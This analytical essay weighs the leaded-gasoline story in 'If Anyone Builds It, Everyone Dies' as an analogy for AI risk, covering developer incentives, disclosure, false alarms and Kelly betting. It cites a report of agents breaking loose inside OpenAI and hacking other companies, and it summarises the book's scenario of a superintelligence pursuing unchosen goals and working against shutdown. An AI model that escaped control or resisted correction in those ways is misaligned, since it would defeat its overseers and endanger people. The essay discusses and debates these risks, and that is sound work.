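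Some commentators think money explains the warnings as well. They say AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from more immediate harms, or to get governments to ban smaller rivals. Alexander calls all these explanations false. He argues that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Some people have risked losing money to give these warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

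Alexander gives strong evidence about where the warnings came from, but less about how money affects what companies do next. One story he repeats suggests a conclusion contrary to his own. The policy adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept responding to the proposal for a coalition by asking how to raise more money and how to win.

Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue for safety. In the Bloomberg interview, he said that withholding its Mythos model from public release because of the risk of hacking had hurt the company commercially, and that cutting off access in China had cost it several hundred million dollars. If his account of his own company is accurate, these sacrifices would distinguish Anthropic from GM, which chose lead over alcohol partly because lead was more profitable.

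### Openness

The sharpest contrast with the lead industry is in who controls the evidence. The Ethyl Corporation vetted the government's research on its product. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. By November, he wrote, the company had begun working with them. Anthropic also publishes redacted reports on the risks of its models.

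Disclosure has been less impressive when something has gone wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July. In August, an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, showed that matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

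A delay of weeks or months is bad, but it is much shorter than the decades the public waited for independent research on leaded gasoline. Some criticism also comes from inside the industry. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He competes with most of that industry, so he is partly accusing his rivals.

His own company faced a similar charge two months later. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Soares. Some signatories run AI companies and may gain from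 embarrassing a competitor, but that hardly applies to the mathematicians and philosophers who signed.

If the signatories are right, Anthropic's published policies protect less than they appear to, because the company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. But because the policies are public, critics can at least notice the change.

### Is it worse to know?

Midgley could say that he expected the exhaust to do no harm. An AI developer who expects a 10 percent chance of extinction and goes to work anyway does not have that excuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. This seems right about blame, and it makes the candid developer look worse than Midgley. But candor is still better for everyone else, because a legislator today can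 quote Hubinger on the danger, whereas Hamilton had to argue against companies that denied it.

Developers usually say they take part because doing so makes the outcome better. Amodei said in June that Anthropic lowers the chance of catastrophe more than it raises it. He thinks a careful company in the lead pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices, though he concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

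Alexander, who supports a global pause, has defended a fallback in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer before rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as the openly nationalist one, because both groups believe they are the good guys and must therefore go faster. He claims only medium confidence in his argument.

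Midgley vouched for his product, while these AI leaders vouch for their own influence on a dangerous race. They profit from their belief at least as much as he did from his, and theirs is harder to check. In 1923, a laboratory independent of GM could have measured the lead in exhaust, but nobody can observe how the AI race would have gone without Anthropic.

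## What the lead disaster can show about superintelligence

Even if AI developers were exactly like Midgley, superintelligence might not turn out like lead. Anyone who argues from one disaster to another has to explain why that disaster is the right comparison and whether the two dangers work the same way. It also matters whether people could recover if the builders were wrong.

Few critics have made these points against the lead story itself. The only one known to address it by name is David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, who responds to it together with the book's other disasters. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, calls the book "full of examples that don't quite make sense," but never mentions Midgley or leaded gasoline. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also criticizes the book generally, for lacking the evidence its title leads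 readers to expect. A favorable reviewer in India's World retells Midgley's story, including his vacation to recover from lead poisoning, and finds the book most powerful here. The review also mentions Freon, which makes it somewhat more likely that the book does too.

### Failed predictions of doom

Shariatmadari objects to selection bias, which means drawing a lesson from cases picked because they fit it. He counters the examples of leaded petrol and Chornobyl with Thomas Malthus's 1798 warning that population would outrun the food supply, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own prediction about nanotechnology. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is also one-sided. It adds Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer, and Napoleon, who lost half a million soldiers in Russia. Both are cases of clever people going wrong,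 and a critic could easily compile an equally long list of people whose predictions were wrong.

Ben Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky argued until at least 1999, when he was about 20, that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010," and would cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at first meant to build a superintelligence quickly enough to manage the danger. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. His views at 20 are weak evidence about his judgment in his forties, but they do show that he has expected extinction within a set period before.

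Other critics compare Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who predicted mass famine in 1968. Big Think points out that the famines never came, and that agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* asks for the latest date by which, if doom hasn't happened, Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong. That is a fair demand of a forecast with a date, but the book's thesis is conditional. It concerns what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, so years without one don't count against it, however many pass. That is a drawback, and it helps explain the title Barnett and colleagues chose.

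Somebody would have to count both the right and the wrong warnings to find out which list is longer. Hansen and Tickner attempted part of this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collecting 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checking the later evidence on each. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence," at least 67 percent, that the risk didn't exist. Four cases qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

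This does not mean that only 4 warnings in 88 are wrong, because Hansen and Tickner began with alleged mistakes, not a sample of all warnings, and their definition leaves out every alarm on which governments took no action. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, although it was a failed warning by any ordinary standard. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized an earlier version of the count for labeling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. So the study gives good reason to distrust lists of false alarms, but it can't show how often warnings are wrong. It also records that false alarms can do harm, as when the response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths.

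### Whether Y2K was a false alarm

Y2K is the hardest of Shariatmadari's examples to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives an estimate of $100 billion for U.S. spending on the problem, and the committee concluded that the effort was justified. Hundreds of computers malfunctioned in January 2000, but none of the failures caused serious disruption.

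Successful repairs and a false alarm would both produce a quiet outcome. One way to tell them apart is to look at the people who made few repairs, as the economist Quiggin does in *Y2K*. He had predicted that even the countries and organizations that made few preparations would see no serious trouble, and he was right. The senators admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising." They also reported that late testing had put the failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, at 0.001 percent. Earlier projections of 2 to 3 percent had been at least 2,000 times as high.

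One reply, made in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, is that software patches distributed worldwide protected people who had not prepared. The Senate committee suspected that countries that had fallen behind did more repair work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed. Many organizations simply set their clocks back. Quiggin agrees that systems which depended critically on correct dates needed fixing, but he objects to spending vast sums on the rest, where he thinks people could have repaired each fault as it appeared. He also notes that almost nobody did serious research on the costs and benefits, then or later.

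The Y2K bug was real, but many forecasters exaggerated its consequences, and the warnings that civilization would collapse were false. The effect of a treaty halting AI development worldwide would be even harder to judge. If nothing terrible happened, supporters would credit the treaty and opponents would call it a waste, and no country would have continued development to provide a comparison.

### What a builder's assurance is worth

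Yudkowsky and Soares can use Midgley's story without knowing how often warnings come true, because its explanation of why builders dismiss a danger would hold either way. But the story can't show how dangerous a product is.

An example with invented numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose that a listener puts the chance that a product is dangerous at 20 percent. Suppose also that builders declare a product safe 99 percent of the time when it is safe, and 95 percent of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such products, 200 are dangerous, and the builders vouch for 190 of them. The other 800 are safe, and the builders vouch for 792. That makes 982 products with an assurance, of which 190 are dangerous:

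190 / (190 + 792) ≈ 19.3 percent

So hearing the assurance lowers the listener's estimate only from 20 percent to 19.3. It offers very little comfort, but it isn't evidence of danger either. The initial 20 percent has to come from elsewhere. For lead, it could have come from what doctors already knew about the metal, but for superintelligence it has to come from arguments like those in the book's earlier chapters.

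With the same numbers, a builder's refusal to vouch for a product is much more informative than an assurance. Builders would refuse in only 18 of the 1,000 cases, and 10 of those products would be dangerous, so the listener's estimate of the chance of danger should rise from 20 percent to about 56 percent. Several heads of AI companies do decline to vouch for their products, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. The 56 percent figure doesn't apply to them, because the rise is that large only when refusals are rare, and such warnings are common among AI developers. Still, their admissions deserve more weight than their promises, because admitting a risk is less convenient for someone with a product to sell.

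### A poison and a system with goals

People had long known that lead was toxic, as Sutton notes. Tetraethyl lead made cars run smoothly, as Midgley intended, and cars that were working properly released the poison in their exhaust. Lead doesn't break down, according to Popular Science's *Thomas Midgley, Jr. may have been the most environmentally disastrous person*, so it built up in air, soil and living bodies. The amount of lead grew as people burned more leaded gasoline, and the level in children's blood fell when people burned less.

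Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a different kind of failure. AI developers adjust trillions of numbers in a system until its outputs are useful, without understanding what goes on inside it. The book compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented birth control. A superintelligence trained this way might likewise pursue goals its developers never chose. In the book's account, it would kill people to use their atoms for something else, not out of hatred.

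Lead has no goals, so its history is no evidence about whether an AI would have any. Lead also could not resist removal, although the Ethyl Corporation fought its removal and lost in court. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would itself work against the people trying to shut it down, and would do so more effectively than any company's lawyers. That makes the outcome they fear far worse than lead. But the strongest evidence lead's critics had was harm that had already happened, such as the poisoned workers Alice Hamilton could point to. The case for fearing superintelligence lacks such evidence because nobody can examine a superintelligence yet.

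Andrew Miller, whose review of the book appeared in November 2025, had already sorted these dangers into separate kinds. In Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), he uses three products of industrial chemistry to describe different ways in which AI could do harm:

| Product | Kind of harm | Miller's AI examples | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | A useful product has harmful side effects that its makers ignore | Hiring software biased against women; companion chatbots that isolate lonely people | Listen to critics before the product spreads |
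| Dynamite | A useful tool is just as useful as a weapon | Autonomous drones | Give defenders wide access to the tools |
| Mustard gas | Release is a grave and immediate danger | Automated design of biological weapons; a rogue superintelligence | Agree internationally not to make or spread it |

Miller draws a general lesson from the lead story that is close to the book's. General Motors wanted a lucrative market and fell into motivated reasoning, so people deciding how fast to develop AI should give its critics at least as much attention as those who "blithely insist that there is no risk." This lesson is about how builders behave. When Miller discusses rogue superintelligence that might kill everyone, he compares it to mustard gas instead of lead.

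Miller's scheme fits the danger the book describes imperfectly, because armies used mustard gas to hurt people, and no AI company is trying to build something that kills its customers. The superintelligence in the book would start as a profitable product whose makers expected it to help, as leaded gasoline did, but its eventual effect would be like a release of mustard gas. The lead story might therefore still help explain how such a thing came to exist. The 1925 agreement that Miller cites as a hopeful precedent also differs from what Yudkowsky and Soares want. It banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries go on making and storing them, whereas they want a treaty that stops anyone from building a superintelligence at all.

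Miller's critical *Book Review*, subtitled "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this," opens with an invented parable that doesn't mention Midgley. In it, an old sage warns that a djinn sealed in a brass vessel would end wars, cure plagues and then destroy every living soul. The adventurer who found the djinn asks why it would want to. The history of lead can't help answer her question, because it is about the djinn's goals.

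### Mistakes that leave survivors

Societies survived leaded gasoline. The children it harmed did not get back what they had lost, but their countries eventually understood the damage and took lead out of car fuel.

Alexander makes recovery central to his argument in "Kelly Bets on Civilization," a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks a world where people invent gasoline, refrigerants and medication, and sometimes cause harm, is "vastly better than one where we never try." He calls technology a great bet, but says a sensible gambler never stakes everything on a bet, however good it is. He thinks people do stake everything when they pursue a technology that could destroy the world.

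The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much money to stake on a favorable bet that one can repeat. If a win pays as much as the stake, the rule is to bet a fraction 2*p* − 1 of one's money, where *p* is the chance of winning. With a 75 percent chance, that fraction is half. A gambler who makes ten such bets and stakes everything each time ends with about 58 times the starting sum on average, but that average comes entirely from the 5.6 percent chance of winning all ten. Otherwise the gambler ends with nothing. A gambler who stakes half each time and wins eight of the ten, the most likely number, ends with 6.4 times the starting sum and can keep betting.

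On this view, lead was a bad loss, but it left people able to make other bets. Alexander is defending gasoline rather than the lead added to it, and the lead was unnecessary. Alcohol also prevented engine knock, so people could have had cars without lead.

Some of Alexander's readers pointed out that the Kelly rule maximizes a gambler's expected benefit only if each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Alexander had asked readers to assume that every dollar is worth the same, and on that assumption a gambler offered good odds should bet everything each time. These readers are right about the mathematics, so the rule can't prove that a small chance of extinction is never worth taking. Whether it is worth taking depends on how much weight a person gives to losing every later chance. Another reader thought that giving up AI would be the real all-or-nothing bet, since people can pursue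 a technology by degrees. But people can reverse a mistaken halt, though they can't recover any lives that better technology would have saved in the meantime.

A more damaging objection is that AI research isn't a single bet. One reader listed the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion as separate bets, and argued that the Kelly rule recommends making many small bets like these and increasing them only while they go well. Collier makes a similar argument about the book, that if AI improves continuously, even quite fast, developers can learn from weaker systems and will have "more than one shot at the goal." Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one, because the system that matters will be the first that people can't switch off or correct. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap in ability, but she thinks they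 do.

The supplement contrasts AI with early rocketry. Max Valier's apprentice could make rockets safer because the explosion that killed Valier left other people alive to study it. If AI development follows the usual course of human recklessness, Yudkowsky and Soares write, it will end in the usual way, but "with no one left behind this time to learn and try again." Any human extinction would leave no one to learn from it, so this point bears on how much caution the risk deserves, not on how large the risk is.

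Lead offers one piece of evidence against relying on small failures to learn how to prevent larger ones. The deaths at Bayway were an early, contained failure, and they prompted bans and an expert study. But the Bayway workers had breathed concentrated vapor and gone mad within days, while the greater harm came from years of low exposure and fell on children. The experts examined only grown men, so they could not have found that harm. Developers who study today's AI systems could make the same error by learning to prevent the failures they have seen while a more capable system fails in another way. The experts of 1926 at least asked the government to keep studying the question. It didn't, but people were still alive half a century later to correct the mistake, which might not be the case after a failure of superintelligence.
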